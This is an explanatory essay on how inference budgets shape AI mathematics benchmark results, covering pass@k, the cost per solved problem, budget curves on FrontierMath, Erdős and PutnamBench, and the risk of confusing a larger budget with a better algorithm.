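The AI Mathematical Olympiad Prize, a series of public competitions for open models, limits both running time and hardware. In its second competition, every entry had five hours on four Nvidia L4 chips to answer 50 problems. That is 20 chip-hours, or an average of 24 chip-minutes per problem. Teams could divide this between longer reasoning and more attempts, and could stop early on easy problems to save time for hard ones. The winning entry, from a team at Nvidia, solved 34 of the 50 problems.

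The organizers also gave problems from that competition to a version of OpenAI's o3 without those limits, and it solved more than any single entry had. An earlier test of the same version showed how much compute a developer can use when nobody fixes the hardware. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) describes testing it on abstract puzzles with either 6 or 1,024 samples per task. The larger setting used 172 times the compute, almost exactly in proportion to the number of samples. Samples can run in parallel, so with enough chips the larger setting need not have taken much longer.

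o3's lead on the Olympiad-style problems therefore mixes a stronger model with a larger allowance, and the scores alone can't separate them. OpenAI hasn't released o3's parameters, so the competitors couldn't put it on the contest's machine to find out.

In the third competition, the leading entry had solved 38 of 50 problems by December 1, 2025, according to a post in *Kaggle, 38/50 already via open models, $2M prize fund* (2025). The problems were new, so this score is not directly comparable with the earlier 34. According to the same post, the limits allowed models up to roughly the size of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model with about 120 billion parameters, in compressed form. A method that needs a model too large for the fixed machine's memory can therefore lose even if it would win with more hardware. The limits apply only to the final run. Teams may train their models beforehand on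 as many chips as they can get, so the contest equalizes inference compute but not training compute.

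## Repeated attempts and the cost of a solved problem

A fixed budget for a problem can pay for one long attempt or several short ones. When a system makes several, developers often report pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

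Suppose a prover succeeds in 1% of its attempts at a problem. A hundred attempts all fail with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so pass@100 is about 63%. The prover needs 69 attempts for an even chance of at least one success, and 459 for a 99% chance.

Nobody knows p in advance, so researchers estimate pass@k from the attempts they have. The estimate is the share of all possible groups of k drawn from those attempts that contain at least one success. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in one of three attempts at the Erdős–Sós conjecture. Two of the three possible pairs of attempts include that success, so the estimate for pass@2 is 67%, though it is very rough with only three attempts.

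The best score among k runs is easy to confuse with pass@k, but it can be lower. Moalla and colleagues ran their h1 harness four times with Claude Opus 4.6 on FormalQualBench, a set of 23 graduate-level theorems. The runs solved 7, 6, 8 and 6 theorems. The average of 6.75 estimates the pass@1 score, and the best score is 8. Pass@4 counts every theorem that at least one run solved, so it is at least 8 and may be higher.

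### Problems of unequal difficulty

The formula works for a single problem, because a model makes new random choices in each attempt. It can give the wrong answer when applied to a success rate averaged over many problems. Suppose a prover succeeds in 1% of its attempts on each of two sets of 100 problems. In the first set, each attempt at any problem has a 1% chance of success. In the second, the prover always solves one problem and never solves the other 99. After 100 attempts at every problem, it will have solved about 63 problems in the first set and only one in the second.

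Real benchmarks fall in between. *AutoformBench* (Arnal, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 341 Lean tasks from 24 advanced mathematical sources, with up to $200 per attempt. It also ran two of the models three times on a sample of 72 tasks to see how much the results varied. The third column below shows what the formula gives for each model's average success rate if all the tasks were equally hard.

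| Model | Tasks solved in each run | Pass@3 if all tasks were equally hard | Actual pass@3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 43, 44, 43 | 67 | 45 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 38, 36, 38 | 64 | 39 |

For each model, 69 of the 72 tasks had the same result in all three runs, probably in part because the attempts were long. Both models could test their proofs in Lean and change direction many times within a run, so starting over helped less. A prover that writes each proof in a single pass, without feedback, would probably gain more from repeated attempts.

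Repeated failure doesn't prove that a system can't solve a problem. If it solves the problem in 10% of its attempts, three attempts in a row will all fail 73% of the time.

### When there is no reliable checker

Without a checker such as Lean, a user has to choose among the candidates, so pass@k can overstate what the user gets.

Suppose a model gives the right answer to a problem in 10% of attempts and the same wrong answer in 30%, with the rest scattered over other wrong answers. Over 20 attempts, the right answer appears at least once with probability 88%, which a grader with the answer key would report as the pass@20. A user who picks one of the answers at random is right 10% of the time. Majority voting, which takes the most common answer, does even worse here, and more attempts make it more likely to choose the wrong answer. It does help when the right answer is also the most common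 one, but *Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El et al., 2025) tested it on models from 2024 and early 2025 and found that the gain rarely justified the cost of the extra attempts.

People can check the candidates instead, but the cost should then include their time. The experts who graded the third batch of First Proof (2026) met for two days. Every submission from one of the five systems, which was built on the open model Kimi K3, contained major errors.

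If a candidate solution costs c to generate and h to check, and a fraction p of candidates are correct, a verified correct solution costs (c + h)/p on average. With c = $1 and p = 1%, that is $100 if checking is free. If an expert charges $100 to check each candidate, it is $10,100, almost all of it spent on checking incorrect candidates.

### How much work one attempt contains

Readers can learn little about effort from even a correct pass@k unless they know how large an attempt is. Moalla and colleagues point out that Goedel-Architect and AxProverBase both report pass@1 on PutnamBench, though one attempt includes 16 revisions of the proof plan in Goedel-Architect and up to 50 rounds of a single agent's loop in AxProverBase. The h1 harness has no fixed number of rounds and continues until it succeeds or runs out of money. Its longest successful attempts took up to 1,123 rounds or 95 hours.

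The definition of an attempt can change which model solves more tasks. In AutoformBench, when a conversation nears the limit of what the model can read at once, the harness replaces it with a summary and the model continues. Arnal and colleagues count everything up to the end of the budget as one attempt. By that definition, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 180 of the 341 tasks and Claude Sonnet 5 solved 152. If an attempt ended at the first summary, DeepSeek would have solved 79 and Sonnet 106. GPT-6 Astra solved 281 either way, since all its successes came before the first summary.

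Pass@k is useful for comparisons only if it comes with a budget per attempt. Pass@1 at $300 per attempt and pass@3 at $100 per attempt have the same maximum cost, so comparing them is at least fair.

### Three ways to report a cost

Suppose a system attempts n problems, solves m of them and spends a total of S dollars. Its cost per attempted problem is S/n, and its cost per solved problem is S/m. The success-conditional cost is the average cost of the successful attempts alone. If each problem gets one attempt, a fraction p of attempts succeed, a success costs s on average and a failure costs f, then

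cost per solved problem = s + f(1 − p)/p.

The first term is the success-conditional cost, and the second is the money spent on failed attempts divided by the number of successes. The second term covers one failure per success when half the attempts succeed, and 99 when one in a hundred does.

On five open Erdős problems, single attempts with h1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded 82.5% of the time on average. Moalla and colleagues report an average cost of $121 for successful attempts, to match how AlphaProof Nexus reports its costs, and $138 for all attempts. Dividing $138 by 82.5% gives about $167 per success. These figures differ only modestly because most attempts succeeded. The way of counting cost mattered more for h1 with Claude Opus 4.7 on the 2025 Putnam competition. Moalla and colleagues report that it solved all 12 problems both at $105.82 per problem for pass@4 and at $29.01 per problem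 for the best of six attempts with failures excluded.

Leaving failed runs out of a cost average is reasonable as long as the success rate and the cost of failure are also reported. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026), a comparison of coding agents on a software task, computes costs only over runs that finished the job, on the grounds that a failed run delivers nothing and averaging it with a successful one gives a number that describes neither. The study also reports the success rate and the cost of failure. Its median failed run used 181,806 input tokens, against 81,510 for the median successful one, so assuming that failed runs use as many tokens as successful ones would underestimate the total.

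The success-conditional cost alone doesn't show how much was spent on failures. OpenAI said it had spent less than $2,000 on each of ten mathematical results in August 2026. Simon Willison (2026) noted that it did not say how many other problems it had spent that much on without solving them. For a larger release in October, *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports results on 372 of about 4,000 problems. If the average failure used as much compute as the average success, the cost per result was about eleven times the success-conditional cost.

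A system can also lower its cost per solved problem by giving up sooner on problems it is unlikely to solve, without getting better at proving theorems. Rögnvaldsson, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing the Cost-Quality Tradeoff of Agentic Theorem Provers in Lean*, built an agent that does this and tested it in simulations that drew on 64 recorded attempts per problem. The possible savings depend on the mix of easy and hard problems. If every problem is easy, giving up sooner saves little because few attempts fail.

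### Cost-of-pass

Erol and colleagues define a version of the cost per solved problem for one model and one problem. If a model m has an expected cost of C per attempt at a problem and succeeds with probability R, then its cost-of-pass is

v = C/R.

This holds because the first success takes an average of 1/R independent attempts. At $2 per attempt and a 1% success rate, the average cost is $200. The cost for any one problem may be much larger, since there is a 37% chance that the first 100 attempts, which cost $200 in total, all fail. If the model can never solve the problem, R is zero and the cost-of-pass is infinite.

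An infinite cost for one problem makes the benchmark average infinite too. Erol and colleagues avoid this by including a human expert as an option and using the cheaper option for each problem. In their results, models with cheaper attempts often cost more to use on hard problems. OpenAI's o3-mini cost about 20 times as much as GPT-4o mini per correct two-digit addition, but on the 2024 AIME, a high-school competition, the average cost per problem with the expert available was $2.03 for o3-mini and $14.67 for GPT-4o mini.

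Cost-of-pass is the average cost of repeating attempts until one succeeds. Someone with a fixed budget may care more about the chance of running out of money before a success. *When Independent Sampling Outperforms Agentic Reasoning* (2026) measures this with −ln(1 − p)/c, where p is the chance that an attempt succeeds and c is its cost. Higher values are better, and the two measures can rank methods differently. If method A costs $1 per attempt and works 1% of the time, and method B costs $60 and works half the time, A has the lower cost-of-pass, at $100 against $120. But with $120 to spend, A has a 70% chance of success and B has a 75% chance. A's average cost is lower because spending on A can stop as soon as a $1 attempt succeeds, while spending on B rises in steps of $60.

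### FrontierMath Erdős at $300 per conjecture

The three cost measures differ widely for FrontierMath Erdős. Bloom, who runs a website that catalogs Erdős's problems, selected its 68 conjectures from about 650 that were still open in August 2026. A conjecture qualified only if a human's solution to it would merit a paper in a high-level journal. Adamczewski and Bloom gave five models one attempt at each conjecture and cut off any attempt that reached $300 or 72 hours. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and an early version of GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1. They worked without human help or internet access but had a computer algebra system and an offline copy of 476,000 mathematics papers. A proof or disproof in Lean counted as a solution.

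GPT-6 Astra solved two problems. It disproved problem 74, a conjecture about infinite graphs, in 15 hours for $218. It also proved problem 126, which is about how many different primes must divide the sums of pairs of numbers from a set, in 16 hours for $247. With $300 for each of the other 66 attempts, the total cost comes to $20,265.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per attempted problem | $20,265 / 68 | $298 |
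| Success-conditional cost | ($218 + $247) / 2 | $232.50 |
| Cost per solved problem | $20,265 / 2 | about $10,100 |

Adamczewski and Bloom divide $300 by the 3% success rate to get a cost of roughly $10,000 per solved problem, which they suggest may be a modest price for solving an important open problem. The other four models used their whole budget on every conjecture and solved none, so they have no finite cost per solved problem.

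The $10,000 is an average over the list, not the cost of solving any particular conjecture. Adamczewski and Bloom later made more attempts with GPT-6 Astra, and every success that cost less than $300 was again on problem 74 or problem 126. The average cost of a solution was $159 for problem 74 and $211 for problem 126. Repeated attempts at $300 are not known to solve any of the others. A second pass through the list at the same budget would probably solve the same two problems for another $20,000.

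The price also includes writing the proof in Lean, which can be much more work than finding it. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) cites another Erdős problem, the unit distance conjecture, as an example. An OpenAI model's solution took 18 pages in ordinary prose, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to derive a deep result that Lean's library lacked. Some of the 66 failures may therefore contain a good idea that the model couldn't formalize within its budget.

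### The pricing error

OpenAI had not published prices for GPT-6 Astra at the time of the tests, so the harness calculated spending at GPT-5.6 Sol's prices of $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens. Willison reports that the actual prices were $10 and $50. Attempts that appeared to stop at $300 really cost between $545 and $572.

Adamczewski and Bloom corrected this afterwards by recalculating the cost of every attempt from its token counts at the actual prices and accepting only solutions that had cost at most $300. This removed one result, a $405 disproof of problem 1, which dates from 1931 and asks how tightly one can pack whole numbers if every subset must have a different sum. The failed attempts needed no correction, since an attempt that fails with $550 would also have failed with $300.

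That last step is slightly risky. Cutting off a long run at a lower cost gives the same result as a smaller budget only if the agent doesn't plan around its budget, and this model could look up how much it had left. When it had really spent $300, the tool showed about $160 spent and $140 left. If the model had known it was running out, it might have hurried to finish a proof or chosen a shorter approach, as Adamczewski and Bloom acknowledge.

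The error also affects the total cost. Adamczewski and Bloom put the run at roughly $20,000, which matches 68 attempts at $300. If the 65 attempts that hit the limit spent $545 to $572 each, the run used about $37,000 of compute. That is a little over $12,000 for each of the three solutions, counting the disproof of problem 1, with an actual limit of around $550. The corrected estimate of $10,000 for a $300 limit is in the same range, so the error has little effect on the estimated cost per solution.

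### What further attempts cost

The later attempts with GPT-6 Astra used larger budgets and various agent settings, and some conjectures got more attempts than others. Adamczewski and Bloom therefore keep these attempts separate from the benchmark score. The original run and the later attempts together solved five of the 68 conjectures.

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
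| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47, $84, $150, $183, $218, $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154, $194, $247, $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405, $1,384 |
| 548 (Erdős–Sós) | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The most expensive solution to problem 74 cost nearly six times as much as the cheapest and took 19 hours instead of five. On a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom found three distinct arguments among the six solutions, so some of the spread may come from which argument the model found. The $218 from the benchmark run is one draw from a wide range. With a $200 limit, that run would have scored zero, even though four of the six attempts at problem 74 and two of the four at problem 126 cost less than $200.

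All the attempts together cost over $220,000, or at least $44,000 per conjecture solved. The 14 successful attempts cost only $4,566, about 2% of the total and an average of $326 each. The rest of the money went to failed attempts, including 172 at 56 conjectures that no attempt solved. If each of those 172 attempts had a 5% chance of success, the probability that all of them would fail is about 1 in 7,000, so the typical chance was probably much lower than 5%.

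By October 29, 2026, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 conjectures, according to the benchmark's page, which Adamczewski and Bloom's project updates. The cost per solved problem applies to one model with one harness and budget, and it can go out of date within weeks.

A few hard problems can account for much of the cost of an easier benchmark too. With GPT-5.5, h1 proved 670 of the 672 PutnamBench problems at an average of $9.17 per problem, or about $6,200 in total. Moalla and colleagues then made eight more attempts at each of the last two. Seven succeeded on one problem and one on the other. The problem with seven successes had received a corrected Lean statement in the meantime, so the earlier failure may have been due to the old statement rather than bad luck. They estimate that these attempts cost $5,839, assuming that all eight attempts at a problem stop once the cheapest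 successful one reaches its final cost. The last two problems cost almost as much as the other 670 and raised the average to $17.86. Letting every attempt run to its end would have raised it to $20.99.

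## How success rises with the budget

A budget curve shows the share of problems solved at each level of spending per problem. In its benchmark run on the 68 FrontierMath Erdős conjectures, GPT-6 Astra solved two, one at a cost of $218 and the other at $247. Its curve is therefore at 0% below $218, 1.5% from $218 until $247, and 2.9% from $247 up to the $300 limit.

Tracing such a curve doesn't take a separate run for each budget. The developer gives every attempt the largest budget and logs how much it had spent when it first succeeded. The curve at any smaller amount b is then

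F(b) = (attempts that succeeded after spending at most b) / (all attempts).

Suppose a system makes five attempts at a problem, with a budget of 10 million tokens each. Three succeed, after 0.4, 2 and 7 million tokens, and two fail. The success rate is 20% at 1 million tokens, 40% at 5 million and 60% at 10 million. The failed attempts stay in the denominator, though they might have succeeded with 20 million. The curve of success rate against budget can never go down, because an attempt counts as a success from its first correct answer, even if the model later replaces that answer with a wrong one.

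### Why each tenfold increase adds about the same

Researchers usually plot spending on a logarithmic scale, where every tenfold increase takes up the same width. Many budget curves are close to a straight line on that scale, so each tenfold increase in spending adds about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. Adamczewski found roughly this pattern on OEIS Open.

A likely reason is that problems differ enormously in how much work they take. Suppose a system needs between $0.10 and $1 for each of 20 problems, between $1 and $10 for each of another 20, and so on up to $1,000, and can't solve the last 20 at all. Each tenfold increase in the budget then adds 20 percentage points, but each gain is more expensive than the one before. Going from $1 to $10 costs at most $9 more per problem, while going from $100 to $1,000 costs up to $900 more.

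Repeated attempts can produce the same pattern. If a system's success rates on different problems are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 1 in 10 attempts to 1 in 100,000, making ten times as many attempts lets it solve roughly another quarter of the problems.

The line has to bend eventually, since no system can solve more than 100% of the problems. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) describes a formula that often fits results from repeated sampling well:

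share solved = exp(a·Cᵇ),

where C is the amount of inference compute and a and b are negative constants. With a = −2 and b = −0.3, the share is 14% at C = 1 and then 37%, 61%, 78% and 88% after each further tenfold increase. The first two increases add 23 or 24 points each, but the next two add only 17 and 10. Someone who measured only the first three points would see an almost perfect straight line and might extend it much too far.

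### Where curves flatten and cross

A curve can also level off well below 100%. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) reports 32 runs of GPT-5 on 290 FrontierMath problems outside Tier 4, and 16 runs of ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI system that could also search the web. The table gives the share of problems that at least one run solved.

| Number of runs | GPT-5 | ChatGPT Agent |
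|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 27% |
| 2 | 35% | 34% |
| 4 | 39% | 40% |
| 8 | 43% | 45% |
| 16 | 45% | 49% |
| 32 | 46% | not run |

For GPT-5, the first doubling added 5.4 points and the last one only 1.5, so Epoch AI guessed that the curve would level off just below 50%. As a check, it picked ten of the unsolved problems at random and had GPT-5 attempt each of them another 100 times. All 1,000 attempts failed. GPT-5 could still have a small chance of solving some of those problems. If a solution takes ten steps and the model gets each step right half the time, it succeeds about once in 1,000 attempts, so 100 attempts will usually all fail.

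Such a ceiling applies only to the model and harness tested. GPT-6 Astra has since solved nearly all of the much harder problems in Tier 4.

The two curves in the table also cross. GPT-5 is ahead after one run and ChatGPT Agent is ahead after four, so the ranking depends on how many runs each system gets. (The table counts runs and not tokens, so it can't show which system is better at equal cost.)

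*Budget Internalization* (Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger crossing between two versions of the small model Qwen3.5-4B. The researchers trained one version further on mathematics problems with a limit of 8,000 tokens per answer, then tested both on 60 problems from the AIME, a high-school competition.

| Token limit in the test | Original model | After further training |
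|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.0% | 1.1% |
| 4,000 | 0.3% | 22.7% |
| 8,000 | 9.2% | 50.4% |
| 16,000 | 34.2% | 56.5% |
| 32,000 | 65.4% | 56.5% |
| 64,000 | 78.8% | 56.5% |

The training seems to have added 41 points at 8,000 tokens and taken away 22 at 64,000. Both results are correct. During training, an answer that reached the limit earned no reward, so the model learned to be brief. With 64,000 tokens available, models trained this way used about 6,200 on average, while the original used 27,300. The original did poorly at small budgets because it ran out of tokens before finishing, which happened on 95% of its attempts at 8,000 tokens.

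Making the trained model write more did not restore the lost accuracy. Zavidnyi and colleagues took a version trained with a 4,000-token limit, removed its final answer and told it to continue, up to four times. Its AIME score with a 64,000-token limit did not change. A single test at the training limit would have missed the loss and ranked the two models in the wrong order for anyone willing to pay for longer answers.

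### The AI Security Institute's study

The UK's AI Security Institute compared budget curves for six models run in the same harness (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*). The models were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4, released between May 2025 and March 2026. The mathematics part of the study used the 12 public FrontierMath problems. Each model attempted each problem five times under each of two feedback conditions, for a total of 720 attempts.

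Each attempt could use up to 10 million input and output tokens combined. When the conversation passed 130,000 tokens, the harness replaced the earlier part with a summary. After submitting an answer, the model could keep working and submit another.

In one feedback condition, the harness told the model whether each answer was correct and ended the attempt at the first correct one. In the other, the harness gave the same neutral acknowledgement after every answer, and the model had to decide whether to try something else. Under both conditions, the harness also ended an attempt when a separate model judged that at least the last three answers were equivalent.

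Raising the token budget from 1 million, a common limit for FrontierMath, to 10 million added an average of 11.7 points across the models. The spread around that average was 11.0 points, so the benefit seems to have varied widely between models. On the study's two software engineering benchmarks, going beyond the usual limits added only 1.3 and 0.3 points.

The gain on FrontierMath was 11.9 points with feedback and 11.4 without, and feedback had no statistically significant effect on whether an attempt eventually succeeded. But McFadyen and colleagues counted an attempt as successful if any of its answers was correct, even when the model never learned which one. Accepting any correct answer, rather than grading only the first, added 7.5 points with feedback and 5.3 without. A user without an answer key couldn't rely on the 5.3 points.

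The curves of the two oldest models, Opus 4 and GPT-5, flattened earlier, while those of the later models generally kept rising at larger budgets. Newer models also tended to gain more from each tenfold increase in budget, so a test with a small budget would have understated how much the models had improved.

A newer model's curve can be higher because the model solves harder problems, because it succeeds more often on problems already within reach, or because it needs fewer tokens. McFadyen and colleagues estimated each effect separately. From the oldest model to the newest, the chance of solving a problem of average difficulty at least twice rose by about 63 percentage points. On problems that a model could solve at least twice, the success rate rose by about 61 points. Output tokens per solution fell by roughly a third, but this estimate was too uncertain to rule out no change.

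The newer models may still have been more efficient. They solved harder problems, which probably take more tokens, and this could hide savings on the easier ones. Comparing token use only on problems that every model solved would help check this, but there were only four, too few for the analysis.

### One long attempt or ten short ones

The same study compared one attempt of a given length with ten attempts of a tenth the length. At a total of 10 million tokens, a single attempt solved 62.5% of the problems on average, and at least one of ten 1-million-token attempts succeeded on 65.3%. The ten short attempts did better only at a total of 9 to 10 million tokens. At smaller totals, each of the ten was too short to get far enough on a hard problem.

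For GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6, one long attempt was still better at 10 million tokens. These models seem to have recovered from wrong starts well enough that starting over helped little. The result probably also depends on the task. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions from many subjects, splitting the budget into ten attempts raised the average score from 41.7% to 60.6%.

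### How little 12 problems can settle

Each of the 12 problems is worth 8.3 points, so the average gain of 11.7 points from a tenfold budget equals about one and a half problems. The 2.8-point advantage of ten short attempts equals a third of a problem. Running every problem many times makes the score on these 12 more precise, but does not show what the results would have been on a different 12.

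The finding that older models flattened earlier is just as fragile. McFadyen and colleagues treat a curve as flat at the end if it rises by less than 1 point per tenfold increase in budget, measured over the last doubling. Each model made 60 attempts in each feedback condition, so a single attempt that first succeeded between 5 and 10 million tokens would add 1.7 points over that doubling. That is equivalent to 5.5 points per tenfold increase, which is enough to move a model from "flat" to "still rising".

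The problems are also public, so newer models may have seen them in training, as the study acknowledges. Errors matter more in such a small set. Epoch AI corrected the statement of one public problem in January 2026, according to the changelog on its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* page. Several models had been giving the right answer to the misstated version.

The exact slope of the FrontierMath curve is not a sound basis for a forecast. The broader finding that newer models solve more problems, and do so more reliably, is much safer because the effects are large and also appeared on the study's software and cybersecurity tasks.

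### The dispute over o3

Publishing a result without its budget can lead to disagreement, as happened with an early FrontierMath score. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved just over 25% of the benchmark, while other models scored below 2% (Fortune, 2025). Epoch AI tested the released version in April 2025 and got around 10%, according to *OpenAI's o3 claimed 25%, independent test says "try 10"* (Gülen, 2025).

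The larger score may have come from a larger budget. In the comments on *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, a forum post from before the April test, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, noted that OpenAI's announcements for o3 and a smaller model, o3-mini, each gave two scores, one of at most 10% and the other of at least 25%. Epoch AI didn't know what produced the higher scores, and Glazer listed extreme compute, tools, a better harness and majority voting as possibilities. He had the reasoning from o3-mini's high-scoring run, which was extremely long, and the model used the extra length to catch its own errors and backtrack. Epoch AI's harness allowed only 100,000 tokens per problem at the time.

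The models also differed. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that OpenAI confirmed that the released o3 was not the model from December, and that users could not get the earlier version's level of test-time compute. According to Candid.Technology, Wenda Zhou of OpenAI said the company had optimized the released model for cost and general usefulness.

Epoch AI also pointed out that OpenAI may have used an older set of 180 problems, while Epoch's test used 290. This difference probably can't explain the whole gap. A score of 25% on 180 problems means o3 solved 45. If the larger set contained all 180 and o3 had solved none of the additional problems, it would still have scored about 16%.

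Others suspected that OpenAI had an unfair advantage because it had paid for the benchmark. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* confirms that OpenAI commissioned the benchmark's 300 core problems. But if o3 had learned the answers in advance, it should have done well at low budgets too, and OpenAI's own lower score was at most 10%. Epoch AI's result four months later agrees with that lower score. Most plausibly, much of the gap came from the budget and the harness, and the change of model contributed an unknown share. OpenAI had in effect published scores at two budgets without disclosing how much it spent on either.

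### When the model knows its budget

Estimating the whole curve from long attempts carries the same risk as the correction for GPT-6 Astra's mispriced attempts, because a model that has been told its token limit may start a long attempt differently from a short one. FrontierMath's standard instructions give the model its limit at the start.

Models vary in how much they adjust to this information. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025) found that agents searching the web chose different strategies when they could see their remaining budget, and got better results with fewer resources. But Zavidnyi and colleagues found that models not trained to do this largely ignored a limit in their instructions. Even a model that tries to pace itself may do it badly, since agents in *BAGEN* (2026) underestimated how much of their budget the rest of a task would use more often than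 they overestimated it.

An older FrontierMath result may show some of this. GPT-5 scored 25% with a limit of 100,000 tokens and 29% with a limit of 1 million, although it had exceeded the smaller limit on only 3% of the problems. Epoch AI compared just one run at each limit, so chance could explain the rest of the gain, but the model may also have worked differently with the higher limit.

If models do adjust their pace to the token budget, a curve from long attempts probably understates success at small budgets, because a model with plenty of tokens left doesn't need to finish quickly. In the AI Security Institute's study, this would make the score at 1 million tokens too low and the gain of 11.7 points too large. It would also put the ten short attempts at a disadvantage, since their results came from the early parts of longer ones.

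*LLM Complexity* (2026) reduces the problem by generating one 16,000-token line of reasoning, cutting it off at each budget and having the model answer from the reasoning up to that point. This works for questions with a final answer, because partial reasoning may already be enough for a good guess. It wouldn't help much with Lean, where an incomplete proof counts as a failure.

The stopping rule also affects the curve. *Budget Boundary Effects in Test-Time Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) replayed 19,200 recorded attempts by an open OpenAI model, gpt-oss-20b, at 120 competition problems. The simulated system made one attempt after another until it reached a token limit, then returned the most common answer. Under a strict rule, it discarded the attempt in progress at the limit, and under a lenient rule, it let that attempt finish. The results for the half of the recordings with longer reasoning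 were:

| Limit | Strict: solved | Strict: tokens used | Lenient: solved | Lenient: tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 18.5% | 4,000 | 61.6% | 18,700 |
| 16,000 | 47.2% | 16,000 | 62.4% | 26,400 |
| 32,000 | 62.0% | 31,900 | 63.3% | 38,100 |

Under the lenient rule, the system used almost five times its token limit at the low end. Plotting success against the limit is therefore misleading, because the curve is almost flat and makes 4,000 tokens look nearly as good as 32,000. Plotting success against the tokens each attempt actually used corrects this. The lenient rule still does well by that measure, with 61.6% success for 18,700 tokens, compared with 62.0% for 31,900 under the strict rule. This may be because the lenient rule lets hard problems run longer and stops early on easy ones.

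A developer can check whether pacing matters for a particular system by making separate attempts at a few smaller budgets and comparing their success rates with the curve from the long attempts. Adding one attempt at 1 million tokens and one at 100,000 for each attempt at 10 million raises the maximum number of tokens by only 11%.

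## How a larger budget can look like a better algorithm

Suppose an established method solves 40% of a benchmark and a new one solves 45%. The developers of the new method will usually credit its design. But budget curves rise, so the old method might also have reached 45% with longer or more numerous attempts. Written out in full, this objection has three premises:

1. With the method held fixed, success rises with compute.
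2. The two results came from different budgets, or at least one of the budgets is unknown.
3. Nobody measured how the old method does at the new method's budget.

If all three hold, the five-point difference in scores could come from the new design, extra spending or both, so it doesn't show whether the new method is better. Statisticians call this confounding, which means that two possible causes changed together.

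### How much extra budget it takes

If the old method gains s points with each tenfold increase in spending, the increase it needs to gain d points is

budget factor = 10^(d/s).

At 10 points per tenfold increase in budget, spending about 3.2 times as much (10^0.5) raises a score by 5 points without any change to the algorithm. Reported costs per problem on PutnamBench differ by far more than that, from $0.17 to more than $200.

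Real curves differ in steepness. The table below applies the formula to some measurements from earlier sections, treating each curve as straight over the relevant range.

| Measurement | Points per tenfold increase | Budget factor for 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 on FrontierMath, from 1 run to 2 | 17.9 | 1.9 |
| Six models on FrontierMath, from 1 million tokens to 10 million | 11.7 | 2.7 |
| GPT-5 on FrontierMath, from 16 runs to 32 | 5.0 | 10 |
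| AlphaProof, from 2 minutes of search to 12 hours | more than 3.9 | less than 19 |

The factor of 10 is a minimum, because GPT-5's curve was levelling off.

The same arithmetic applies to Humanfia's 24.4-point lead over Goedel-Architect on PutnamBench, at about a hundred times the cost. That is two tenfold increases, so Goedel-Architect would need to gain 12.2 points from each to match Humanfia. The average gain per tenfold increase on FrontierMath is close to that, but the gain on PutnamBench could be very different. If it were only 5 points per tenfold increase, the larger budget would account for 10 of the 24.4 points, and the model or the method would have to account for the rest.

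### Compute-equivalent gain

When both budget curves are available, the distance between them can be measured vertically or horizontally. The vertical gain is the difference in success at the same budget. The horizontal gain, called the compute-equivalent gain, is the factor by which the old method's compute would have to grow to match the new method's result.

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) introduces the compute-equivalent gain, a measure for improvements that developers add to a model after training it. If a model trained with compute C receives such an improvement, and a model without it would need an estimated training compute of C′ to perform equally well, the gain is C′/C. The same calculation works for inference compute.

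Suppose that at $10 per problem the old method solves 40% and the new one solves 55%, a gain of 15 points at equal cost. If the old method gains 10 points per tenfold increase in budget, it needs 10^1.5 times the budget, or about $316 per problem, to reach 55%, so the new method's compute-equivalent gain is about 32. If the old method gained 20 points per tenfold increase, the compute-equivalent gain would be only 5.6. A large compute-equivalent gain can therefore mean that the new method is very good or that the old one makes poor use of extra compute.

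Most studies with matched budgets report only the vertical gain. *CoT²-Meta* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests a method that decides which lines of reasoning a model should extend, repair or abandon. Every method in the comparison used the same model and had the same maximum budget, which covered the calls that evaluate and steer the reasoning as well as the calls that write it. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the new method scored 92.8%, compared with 89.2% for the strongest rival and 84.2% for a simple best-of-16 approach. The second premise is false for this comparison, so a larger budget can't explain the lead.

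Ma and colleagues also report 78.5% for a single attempt. Going from one attempt to 16 added 5.7 points, or roughly 4.7 points per tenfold increase. At that rate, plain sampling would need about 66 times its 16-attempt budget, or more than 1,000 attempts, to reach 92.8%. This assumes that the gain per tenfold increase stays constant far beyond the range they measured, which is doubtful.

*Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* compares version 3 of the chess program Stockfish, from 2013, with version 13, from 2021. In short games, version 3 needed about 32 times as much compute to play as well as version 13. Over the same eight years, a good desktop processor became about eight times faster. Giving version 3 eight times the compute raised its rating by 189 points, which is half of the gap between the versions on one rating list and 30% of the gap in the Stockfish team's own tests.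 Comparing the compute needed for equal play avoids this disagreement between rating scales, and by that measure faster processors brought three doublings of compute while better software brought the equivalent of five.

### One pair of methods, several answers

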